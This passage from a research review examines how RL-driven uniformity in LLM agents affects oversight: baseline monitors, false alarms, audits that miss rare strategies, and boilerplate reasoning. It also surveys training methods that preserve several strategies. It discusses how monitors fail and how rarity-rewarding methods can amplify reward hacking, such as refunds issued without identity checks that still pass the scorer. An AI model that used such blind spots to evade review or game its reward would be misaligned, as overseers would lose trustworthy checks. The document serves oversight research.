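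Consistency improved little with capability. Outcome consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Over the same period, the models' accuracy rose steadily, and they became better at estimating their own chance of success.

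The newer models have probably had more RL than those of 2024, so if RL reliably made agents uniform, one might expect the newer models to be clearly more consistent. But the models differ in many other ways, and the study doesn't compare any model before and after RL.

By contrast, a smaller study, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), found that the most accurate of four models was also the most consistent on 200 questions that required searching for documents. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared six models on 19 office tasks and found that GPT-4.1-mini was at least as consistent as the larger GPT-4.1. Neither study tested enough models to establish a general trend.

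All three studies repeat identical requests, but real customers phrase the same request in different ways. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, some models became much less accurate. A shop that tests one wording therefore can't assume the agent will behave the same way with another.

### Compliance audits

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents are harder to audit for compliance when their action sequences vary. Suppose a shop must show that its agent confirms a customer's identity before opening an account. If the agent always does this in its first step, an auditor can check every log with a short script. But if it sometimes asks for a postcode, sometimes matches an order number and sometimes relies on an earlier login, the auditor has to decide whether each sequence satisfies the rule. The researchers also argue that a coding agent's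 work is harder to review and undo when the steps come in a different order each time, even if the final code is correct.

They write that an agent that rigidly follows one sequence "may be easier to audit but less adaptive", and they let users leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score. They also warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

An auditor also sees many kinds of cases, so it matters whether an agent behaves similarly across tasks as well as on repeated attempts at one task. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) study this difference in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* and argue that a consistent system can be "characterized, anticipated, and trusted within known bounds".

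Researchers described 9,191 runs by six agents on software-repair tasks using 12 features, such as a run's length and its share of file edits. They trained a model to predict success from these features, calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and measured how similar these contributions were between runs. For an agent based on Llama-405B, the similarity was 0.35 between repeated attempts at the same task but only 0.07 across tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.81 and 0.83.

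The comparison between models is weak. All the Llama agents used the same surrounding software, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also disappeared when the researchers compared the 12 features directly, so it depends on the prediction model, which was only moderately accurate. But the distinction matters for oversight, because an overseer must still learn several routines if an agent has one for each kind of task.

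### Monitoring against a baseline

A baseline monitor compares each new run with a record of normal ones. Developers collect runs they have already checked and reduce each one to a few features, such as the order of its tool calls. The monitor estimates how common each pattern is and raises an alert when a new run's pattern is rarer than some threshold. A person looks at each flagged run and decides whether anything is wrong.

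Monitors can oversee agents the way computer security finds intrusions, by flagging departures from normal behavior. In *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection*, Lee and Xiang explain why this works better when behavior is regular. If a user's log contains only mail commands, its entropy is zero, and a single rule can flag anything else. If the log contains many kinds of command, the monitor needs a more complex model of what is normal. For sequences, they use the entropy of the next event given the events before it. When this is low, the monitor can predict the next event well enough to detect an unexpected one.

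The duplicate-charge case shows the effect on false alarms. Suppose 10 runs in every 1,000 are faulty, and each of them issues a refund without opening the payment record. The monitor flags every run that does this. The uniform agent also skips the payment record in 2% of its normal runs, for instance when a colleague has already confirmed the charge. The varied agent skips it in 40% of its normal runs, because it often asks the customer instead:

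| | Uniform agent | Varied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Normal runs flagged | about 20 of 990 | 396 of 990 |
| Alerts that are real | 1 in 3 | 1 in 41 |

The monitor catches every faulty run in both cases, but the varied agent produces 20 times as many false alarms. A reviewer who finds one real fault in 41 alerts may soon stop reading them carefully. Unless the monitor checked different features, it could reduce these false alarms only by flagging fewer refunds of this kind, and it would then miss some of the faulty ones.

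A better description of normal behavior can remove much of this disadvantage. The shop could instead flag only refunds where the agent neither opened the payment record nor got the customer's confirmation. If the varied agent does neither in 3% of its normal runs, false alarms fall from 396 to about 30. But this rule misses any faulty run in which the agent asked the customer and misread the reply. The shop also needs enough checked examples of each strategy to know how the agent normally behaves. An agent with three well-documented strategies can therefore be nearly as easy to monitor as an agent with one, but only after more work.

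Several systems apply this idea to language-model agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual structure of an agent's tool calls and flags runs that break the expected order or contain steps that don't make sense together. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to check a run as it proceeds and stop it before the next step if something looks wrong. Arigbabu suggests an alert for a sudden rise in tool entropy on tasks where the agent normally uses one retrieval tool, but only as a reason to inspect the run.

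The detectors' reported performance varies widely. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis is accurate but needs labeled templates for each scenario, while another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless runs. The detectors worked on different agents and tasks, so the results don't show whether uniform agents were easier to monitor.

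Yagubyan proposes a check that takes less work, comparing only a run's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. When two runs of the same task diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. But a divergence is not necessarily a fault. In Mehta's experiment, agreement between runs at the second step predicted little better than chance whether the agent's usual answer was correct.

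### Rare strategies are hard to find by random audit

RL often leaves an agent with one dominant strategy and a few rare ones, and this can be awkward for an auditor who samples runs at random. If a strategy makes up a share s of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n audits is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Compare an agent that uses six strategies equally often with one that uses a single strategy in 95% of runs and five others in 1% each:

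| | Six equal strategies | One at 95%, five at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.58 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Audits for a 95% chance of seeing a given strategy | 17 | 299 for a given rare one |
| Audits for a 95% chance of seeing all six | 27 | 457 |

The narrowed agent has much less strategic variety, but an auditor needs nearly 18 times as many runs to find one of its rare strategies. An auditor who reads 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing any given rare strategy. The shop might conclude that the agent never hands cases over, when it does so in 1% of runs and leaves out the order number each time.

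A fault in a strategy this rare affects at most 1% of cases, so missing it usually does less harm than missing a fault in the main routine. At 100,000 cases a month, however, that is still up to 1,000 customers. The harm may also be out of proportion to the frequency, because an agent may turn to an unusual strategy when the case is unusual.

A baseline monitor largely solves this problem if the log shows which strategy the agent used. The monitor can check every run and flag the 5% that don't follow the main routine, and the auditor can sample from those. Each rare strategy makes up a fifth of that group, so 14 audits give a 95% chance of seeing a given one. Narrowing therefore makes random audits less effective on their own and increases the benefit of adding a monitor.

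### When the routine itself is wrong

A baseline reflects the agent's common behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct. When the uniform agent mistakes a card hold for a completed charge, every step still matches the baseline, so the monitor raises no alert. The monitor also raises no alert when an airline agent accepts a booking reference as proof of identity, if the agent has always done so. If the agent had normally asked for more proof, the monitor could have flagged the runs where it didn't.

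*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly by its result, as anything that interrupts a task or stops the agent from completing it effectively. By that definition, the mistaken refunds are anomalies even though they are routine. Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that no single detection method can cover the many ways agents go wrong. To catch mistaken refunds, the shop needs to check outcomes, for example by comparing refunds with the bank's final statement.

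Consistent behavior can also make a wrong answer look trustworthy. Yagubyan ran each task ten times per model. In the more consistent half of the model–task combinations, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which required the agent to use a set list of tools and so counted some departures as failures. Task difficulty could explain another part. In Mehta's data, agents were correct on 82–87% of the questions they approached in at most two ways, and on 41–65% of those they approached in four or more. Among easy questions, the gap was smaller for every model and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

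Mehta also tested how well disagreement between runs reveals failures. The measure in the fourth column below, AUROC, is the chance that a question the agent got wrong ranks as more suspicious than one it got right, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. The last two columns suppose that an overseer accepts an answer only when three runs agree:

| Model | Correct in one run | Action sequences in 10 runs | AUROC | Answers accepted | Accepted but wrong, share of all questions |
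|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 0.62 | 61.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 | 55.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 0.78 | 64.7% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 0.71 | 53.8% | 6.9% |

Failures were hardest to detect in Claude, the most consistent model. It made 61% of its errors on questions where it used at most two action sequences, compared with 25% for Llama.

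Oversight suffered less in practice than the AUROC figures suggest. With Claude, the overseer would accept slightly more wrong answers than with Llama, but would have to review 38% of the questions instead of 46%. Mehta's scoring also overstates the number of repeated errors. About 30% of the answers to hard questions scored as consistently wrong were correct but worded differently from the reference, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

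These results are evidence against relying on repeated runs to check a uniform agent, but they don't test a baseline monitor. The four models compared also come from different companies and differ in accuracy and training as well as consistency.

### What a correction changes

Uniformity does help once the shop finds the fault, because the shop has one routine to correct and can replay the failed cases to confirm that the correction works. With three strategies, it would have to check whether the same misunderstanding about card holds affects each one.

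But the correction can make the baseline out of date. Suppose the shop tells the agent to ask the customer whenever a charge might be temporary, and this happens in 10% of cases. A monitor that still uses the old baseline will flag about 100 correct runs in every 1,000. Lee and Xiang note that new legitimate behavior often causes such false alarms, and propose measuring how much new logs differ from old ones before reusing a baseline. Rabanser and colleagues add that even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behavior elsewhere, so the shop should repeat its tests on other kinds of cases, including those the correction was not meant to affect.

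### Reasoning that fits every case

Overseers often read an agent's written reasoning as well as checking its actions. This helps less under template collapse, in which the reasoning no longer depends on the task. Suppose the agent writes "I have verified the charges and this refund complies with policy" before every refund. Reading that sentence doesn't help an overseer tell a correct refund from a mistaken one. If the agent instead writes that the second charge is still pending, the overseer can spot the mistaken refund before it is sent.

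An agent with a uniform strategy can still write specific text. It can check the records every time and note the date, amount and status of each charge. Its wording can also vary while its behavior stays the same. In Yagubyan's experiment, the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same. Yagubyan therefore recommends testing agents on their tool calls instead of their messages. The shop could also require the agent to record each charge's status in a separate field, which a program can compare with the payment record.

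### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured both strategic variety and overseer accuracy in the same agents before and after RL. Mehta's comes closest because it measures variety and failure detection together, but it compares finished models. A direct test would need at least three versions of one agent: the model just before RL, the same model after ordinary RL, and a version trained with RL to the same success rate that keeps more of its strategies. Without the third version, researchers couldn't separate the effect of losing strategic variety from RL's other effects.

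The tasks should permit several strategies and have outcomes that a program can check, as in the refund case. Researchers would run each version many times per task, label the strategies from the tool calls, and check a sample of the labels by hand. They would then build a baseline monitor for each version from the same number of checked runs. People and a fixed judge model would also review individual runs with the version hidden.

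Only some of the faults should change the agent's routine. A payment tool that returns an error may lead the agent to take unusual steps, whereas a card hold listed as a completed charge leaves the steps unchanged. Every version should face the same faults. Because the trained versions will fail less often, the reviewers should see equal numbers of failed and successful runs from each version.

The main result would be the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, such as 90%, reported separately for the two kinds of fault. The researchers should also record how long each review takes and how many failures no overseer catches. They would need about 200 independent failures from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%. Failures on the same task tend to coincide, so those 200 should come from many tasks. Repeating the RL with several random seeds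 would show whether the result depends on which strategy happened to become dominant.

If uniform agents are easier to oversee, the narrowed version should produce fewer false alarms when a fault disrupts its routine. If uniform agents fail together, comparing its runs should miss more of the faults that leave the routine intact. Both could happen in the same experiment, and the better agent for a shop would then depend on which kind of fault is more common there and which does more harm.

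## Training methods that keep several strategies

The missing experiment requires an agent that RL has made reliable but that still uses several strategies. Several training methods are designed to produce such an agent by changing a run's score, its advantage or the examples the model trains on. Researchers have tried only some of these methods on agents that act over many steps.

### Credit for differing from the group

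Fu and colleagues call their method Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO). The designer first chooses a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes the important features of a run. Fu and colleagues wrote two descriptors for the household tasks in ALFWorld. The action descriptor records what share of the agent's actions belonged to each of 15 types, such as opening, heating or picking up an object. The location descriptor records what share of its moves went to each place in the house.

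An obvious way to use the descriptors is to add a bonus to every run in a varied group, but this has no effect. If D is the diversity of the group and λ is the weight of the bonus, then

(rᵢ + λD) − mean(r + λD) = rᵢ − mean(r).

In the group of eight support runs used earlier to explain GRPO, the mean score was 0.75. Giving every run a bonus of 0.2 raises the mean to 0.95, but a successful run still scores 0.25 above the mean.

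TJPO instead gives each run its own credit, equal to its average distance from the other runs in the group:

cᵢ = 1/(G − 1) × Σ d(φ(τᵢ), φ(τⱼ)),

summed over the other runs j, where G is the number of runs. The software subtracts the group's average credit, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by λ and adds the result to the run's advantage.

Suppose the shop's descriptor records only whether a run asked first, checked the records or handed the case over. In the group of eight runs, three asked first, four checked the records and one handed the case over. With λ at 0.3, the value used in most of the experiments, the advantage of the successful hand-off rises from +0.58 to +1.27. The advantage of a successful run that asked first rises slightly, to +0.65, while that of a successful run that checked the records falls to +0.34. Every successful run still has a positive advantage, but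 the rarest strategy gains the most.

The credit doesn't depend on whether the run succeeded, so the run that asked first and misread the reply also gains a little, from −1.73 to −1.65. Unusual runs still earn credit if all eight fail. If all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the group under ordinary GRPO, while TJPO still trains it to vary its runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the absolute size of the differences between runs. If seven runs are identical and the eighth differs, the eighth gains about 0.79, whether the difference is a new strategy or one extra step. A descriptor that includes trivial details will therefore reward trivial variety as strongly as a new strategy.

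### What TJPO changed on household tasks

The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model and eight runs on each of 128 tasks. The baseline was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken in the same situation. TJPO adds its credit to GiGPO's advantages.

| Training | Success | Distance between runs, by action | Distance between runs, by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
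| GiGPO, with a penalty on repeated words when sampling | 92.3% | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| TJPO with the action descriptor | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO with the location descriptor | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

The location descriptor raised the distance between successful runs by about half and lowered the success rate by 1.1 percentage points, which is within sampling error. The action descriptor lowered the success rate by 4.8 points. Penalizing repeated words changed neither distance much, so this kind of variety doesn't come from sampling less repetitive text.

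The effects on success were reversed when Fu and colleagues used their alternative, determinant-based measure of diversity. The action descriptor then did not reduce success, while the location descriptor reduced it to 87.8%. They trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may reflect chance more than the choice of descriptor.

Increasing the weight λ had diminishing returns. At 0.1, the location distance was 0.094 and success was 92.1%. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 raised the distance only from 0.132 to 0.136, with success at 90.0%. Successful runs were also shorter at 0.5 than under the baseline (8.1 steps against 9.2), so the agent wasn't increasing the distance by wandering.

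In one task, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The baseline took the same route in seven of eight runs, going to the countertop, then the dresser, then the cabinet. The TJPO agent went straight to the toilet for the bottle in three runs, looked on the countertop first in four, and used the dresser in one. All 16 runs succeeded. In a second task, cleaning a ladle, the baseline did the same thing in all eight runs, while the TJPO agent fetched a different ladle in two.

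These differences are in where the agent looks for an object. Once it finds the spray bottle, it always picks up the bottle, walks to the cabinet, opens it and puts the bottle inside.

TJPO also worked in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Using a descriptor for pairs of consecutive moves raised the corresponding distance from 0.015 to 0.068, and the agent solved 84.3% of the puzzles. Using a descriptor for the squares visited raised the corresponding distance from 0.009 to 0.052, and the agent solved 80.6%.

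### When the usual route is blocked

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They chose 15 household tasks in which the agent could find a suitable object in either of two kinds of place, and replayed solutions to confirm that both options worked. In one test, they made one kind of place unavailable without telling the agent. In another, the user asked the agent to avoid that kind of place, and a run counted as a success only if the agent obeyed. They ran each test for both kinds of place in turn, giving 30 cases with eight runs each. The TJPO agent used the location descriptor with λ at 0.5.

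| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Places made unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Places ruled out by the user | 77.1% | 85.4% |

The gain when places were unavailable probably comes from what the agent does after it meets a blocked place, not just from luck in avoiding one. An agent that always starts at the dresser meets a blocked place in every run when the dresser is blocked, and in none when the other place is. An agent that starts at each place half the time meets one in half its runs either way. Averaged over the two cases, both agents meet a blocked place equally often.

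This is the most direct evidence that training for variety can make an agent more robust, but it is limited. The gain was 18 of 240 runs when places were unavailable and 20 of 240 when the user ruled them out. Runs on the same case tend to fail together. If their failure correlation were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the gain. Comparing both agents on the same cases reduces this error somewhat. The tasks also suit the method, because the researchers chose tasks with alternatives in different locations and trained the agent to vary its locations.

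### Trying other actions from the same point

TJPO can only give credit to strategies that the agent tries. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DDO, that searches for alternatives deliberately. DDO returns the environment to a point midway through a successful run and uses a much larger model to generate different actions. The larger model then plays each alternative to the end to determine which ones also succeed.

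DDO then trains the agent on pairs of these alternatives. The agent does no new runs during this training, so DDO is a form of preference training, not RL. When one alternative succeeds and the other fails, the agent learns to prefer the one that succeeds. When both succeed, it learns to choose between them at target odds, usually the square root of the starting model's odds, which turns a 90:10 split into 75:25.

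Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on two game environments and on WebShop, the simulated online shop. They counted distinct successful strategies as a share of all runs, after removing surface differences between action sequences:

| Training | Success | Distinct successful strategies per run |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66% | 0.36 |
| SFT, then DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| SFT, then DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

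Part of DDO's lead comes from its higher success rate, because only successful runs can add to the count. Dividing the second column by the first gives 0.53 distinct strategies per success for DDO, 0.55 for SFT alone, and 0.46 for DPO. DDO therefore seems to have preserved SFT's variety, which DPO reduced, rather than added to it.

Sampling the DPO agent at a much higher temperature brought its variety score to 0.39, close to DDO's, but it still succeeded in only 67% of runs. In another test, Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful run with a different valid one and let the agent continue. The DDO agent still completed the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO agent.

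The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A shop can't undo a refund to see what would have happened if the agent had asked a question instead, so it would have to collect the alternatives in a simulation.

### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

MARA, the change to the rewards proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, alters what the best policy looks like. The designer sets a threshold τ above which a run counts as good. Among the good runs in a batch, the software picks the one the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor z. Every good run y then receives the reward

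R̄(y) = R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

while runs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The less probable a good run is under the reference model, the larger its reward.

Substituting the new reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes each good run's probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

The right-hand side is the same for every good run, so the best policy makes all of them equally probable.

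The adjustments are tiny. With β at 0.001, a good run that is ten times less probable than the anchor gains only 0.0023. MARA also removes small differences in score above the threshold. If the shop deducts 0.05 from every run that asks a question and sets the threshold at 0.9, the deduction no longer puts asking first at a disadvantage to checking the records.

For agents, however, giving every good run equal probability can still favor some strategies over others. A hand-off may need one short message, while asking a question starts a conversation that could go well in thousands of different wordings. In theory, the best policy would then ask in nearly every case, because more of the good runs involve asking. To balance the strategies, the designer would have to apply the formula to the probability of the strategy instead of the full text.

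In their simplest test of MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which were correct. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs ended near an even split, and the answers were still correct. They did not test MARA on a multi-step agent.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model on creative requests. With MARA, it gave 4.1 to 4.6 functionally distinct answers per request, depending on the type of KL penalty, compared with 4.0 both under GRPO and before training. A reward model not used in training also gave the MARA answers higher scores. But the answers' embeddings were no farther apart than under GRPO, and closer together than before training. In a third test, on designing molecules, MARA found 4–12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the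 existing method. These results fit the researchers' summary that diversity improves "with no loss in quality", but none of the tests involved tools or a user who replies.

### Dividing the reward by how common the outcome is

IPS-GRPO, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, counts how often each outcome occurs in the group and divides the reward by that share:

r̃ = r / max(p̂, ε),

where p̂ is the outcome's share of the group and ε is a floor that keeps rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

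The designer has to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose the shop treats each combination of strategy and result as a separate one, and sets ε at 0.1. The group of eight runs on the duplicate-charge task then gives:

| What happened in the run | Runs | Share of group | Scaled score | Scaled score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first, then refunded the right charge | 2 | 0.250 | 4.00 | +1.00 |
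| Asked first, then misread the reply | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Checked the records, then refunded the right charge | 3 | 0.375 | 2.67 | −0.33 |
| Checked the records, then refunded a different order | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Passed the case on with the right facts | 1 | 0.125 | 8.00 | +5.00 |

The scaled scores for each successful strategy add up to 8, so the common strategy no longer has an advantage from appearing more often. But the mean is now 3, and a correct refund after checking the records scores below it, so training makes those runs less likely although the agent did nothing wrong. With ε at 0.2, the hand-off's score drops to 5, and the correct refunds score 0.04 above the mean.

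If the shop instead defines the outcome by the final state of its database, all five correct refunds share one outcome, and each gets a scaled score of 1.6, whichever strategy produced it. IPS-GRPO would still protect the hand-off, but it would not keep the agent from losing the strategy of asking first. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar loss in their grid world, where the trained policy kept reaching both goals but used only a few of the paths to each.

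For a simple learner with one adjustable number per outcome, training converges when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If three strategies succeed and each scores 1, the agent would use each in a third of cases. A shop that accepts hand-offs to staff may still not want to pay them to handle a third of its duplicate charges. Graded scores create another problem, because the agent would still produce an outcome that scores 0.5 half as often as one that scores 1.

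The method greatly increased coverage in HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes hypotheses that fit some data and the full list of valid hypotheses is known:

| Task | Valid answers found, GRPO | Valid answers found, IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Coverage on the causal task depended heavily on the group size and the floor. With groups of eight, it was 27.5% at a floor of 0.1 and 42.0% at 0.2. With groups of four, it was only 17.6%, because so few samples give a very rough estimate of how common each outcome is. IPS-GRPO also found more high-scoring molecules than the existing method. Sinha and colleagues didn't test IPS-GRPO on a language-model agent that acts over several steps.

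### Holding entropy at a target

Petrenko and colleagues did train multi-step agents, but they measured policy entropy instead of strategies. Their REPO methods change the advantage of each token according to how probable the token was. In the version they tested most, REPO-R, the new advantage is

A × (1 − ζ log π) when A is positive, and A × (1 + ζ log π) when A is negative.

Because log π is negative, a positive ζ gives rare tokens a larger reward in good runs and a smaller penalty in bad ones. At the largest ζ allowed, 0.05, a token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more reward or 23% less penalty, while a token with a probability of 90% is almost unaffected.

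The software measures the agent's entropy at the start of training and uses it as the target. When entropy falls below the target, ζ doubles. When entropy rises above the target, ζ halves, and it eventually turns negative if entropy stays too high.

ADAPO instead adjusts the clipping limit in DAPO, the method it builds on. DAPO lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% in one round of updates before clipping. ADAPO varies this limit between 20% and 32%, raising it when entropy is too low and lowering it when entropy is too high.

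The agents in AppWorld write code to operate simulated apps. The table shows average results over three training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. RLOO is the method that uses each batch of runs only once:

| Training | Success, normal tasks | Success, harder tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R, based on GRPO | 73% | 54% | +7% |
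| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO, based on DAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Controlling entropy improved success here. REPO-R also kept entropy close to the target, while entropy doubled under ADAPO. But RLOO lost more than a third of its entropy and still did best on the harder tasks, so more entropy doesn't always mean a better agent.

On competition mathematics, the same control lowered accuracy. ADAPO nearly tripled the 32-billion-parameter model's entropy, but the model solved 46% of one year's problems, compared with 51% when trained with GRPO and 49% with REPO-R.

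Preserving entropy also helped agents learn a second task. Models trained on mathematics with GRPO learned less from later training on AppWorld than models trained with REPO-R, and the same was true when AppWorld came first. This matters to a shop that expects to retrain its agent when policies change. But these results don't show whether the agents kept more than one way of doing each task.

### Replaying stored solutions

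ELITEREPLAY, the text-to-SQL method of Moussa and colleagues, collects varied solutions before RL and shows them to the model throughout RL. The first stage builds an archive for 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions. The starting model writes some solutions, and a second language model uses them to list possible approaches. The archive has a slot for each combination of approach and query structure.

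The search then picks an approach that the archive lacks for a given question, shows the starting model an existing solution, and prompts it to write a new one using the missing approach. If the new query is correct, it goes into the slot for the approach it actually uses. If that slot already holds a solution, the shorter of the two stays.

In the second stage, the model trains on two objectives at once:

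loss = (1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × replay loss.

The replay loss is lower when the model gives the archived solutions a higher probability. Its weight μ is only 0.05, but it applies at every step. On BIRD, the set of database questions used for training, Moussa and colleagues compared the full method with two altered versions:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
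|---|---|---|---|
| ELITEREPLAY | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| SFT on the archive, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Plain GRPO also ended with 3.0 strategies, so showing the model varied examples only before RL had no lasting effect on variety. The model had to keep seeing them during RL. Replaying even ordinary samples throughout training preserved most of the variety, and searching for rare approaches added the rest. Single-attempt success was 4.4 points lower with replay than without it.

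ELITEREPLAY kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies on BIRD, while the other methods, including the forward KL penalty of Li and colleagues, kept 34–39%. On Spider, whose databases were not used in training, ELITEREPLAY also had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 78.6% compared with at most 76.2% for the other methods.

The stored variety also helped with questions that had two meanings. "Employees of a department" could mean current staff or everyone who ever worked there. In 128 attempts, the ELITEREPLAY model wrote correct queries for both meanings on 27.0% of such questions, compared with 4.2% for the GRPO model and 37.0% for the starting model.

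The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model that answers with a single query, not an agent. For a support agent, a stored run would include the customer's replies and the tools' results. Training on that run teaches the agent what to do in that conversation, but the next customer may reply differently.

### What the extra strategies cost an overseer

Each strategy that training preserves needs its own review. Suppose reviewers examine 300 runs and find no faults. If all the runs use one strategy, the reviewers can be 95% confident that its fault rate is below 1%. If the runs are split evenly among three strategies, the reviewers have only 100 runs of each, and can only be 95% confident that each strategy's fault rate is below 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% for each strategy would take 900 runs without a fault.

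A greater danger is that these methods can amplify behavior that passes the scorer but breaks the rules. Suppose the single hand-off in the group of eight were instead a refund to a customer whose identity the agent never verified. The scoring program checks only that the right charge was refunded, so it gives the run a 1. Ordinary GRPO scores this run 0.25 above the mean, like any other success. IPS-GRPO scores it 5 above the mean, higher than any other run in the group, because no other run resembles it. TJPO does something similar if its descriptor records identity checks, and MARA raises the reward if the run is unlikely under the reference model.

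Ordinary RL can also teach a model to exploit a flawed scorer, but a rare exploit has to compete with common, legitimate successes. Methods that favor rarity reduce that competition. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behavior if the reward doesn't penalize it enough, and Fu and colleagues recommend combining their method with safety constraints. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RL, simply weakening the KL penalty can widen coverage but often leads to reward hacking or a lower single-attempt success rate.

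Designers can reduce the danger before training starts by scoring every breach of policy as a failure and by leaving required steps, such as identity checks, out of the descriptor, so that skipping one earns no credit. TJPO should also give credit only to successful runs, which would be a small change to the method. With ELITEREPLAY, reviewers can check the solutions themselves, because the archive is a fixed list that they can read and remove entries from before the model trains on any of them.

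The ALFWorld agents trained by Fu and colleagues would also be a good starting point for the missing oversight experiment. The baseline and the agent trained with the location descriptor started from the same model, had the same training budget and differ by only about one point in success rate, but one varies its routes much more than the other.
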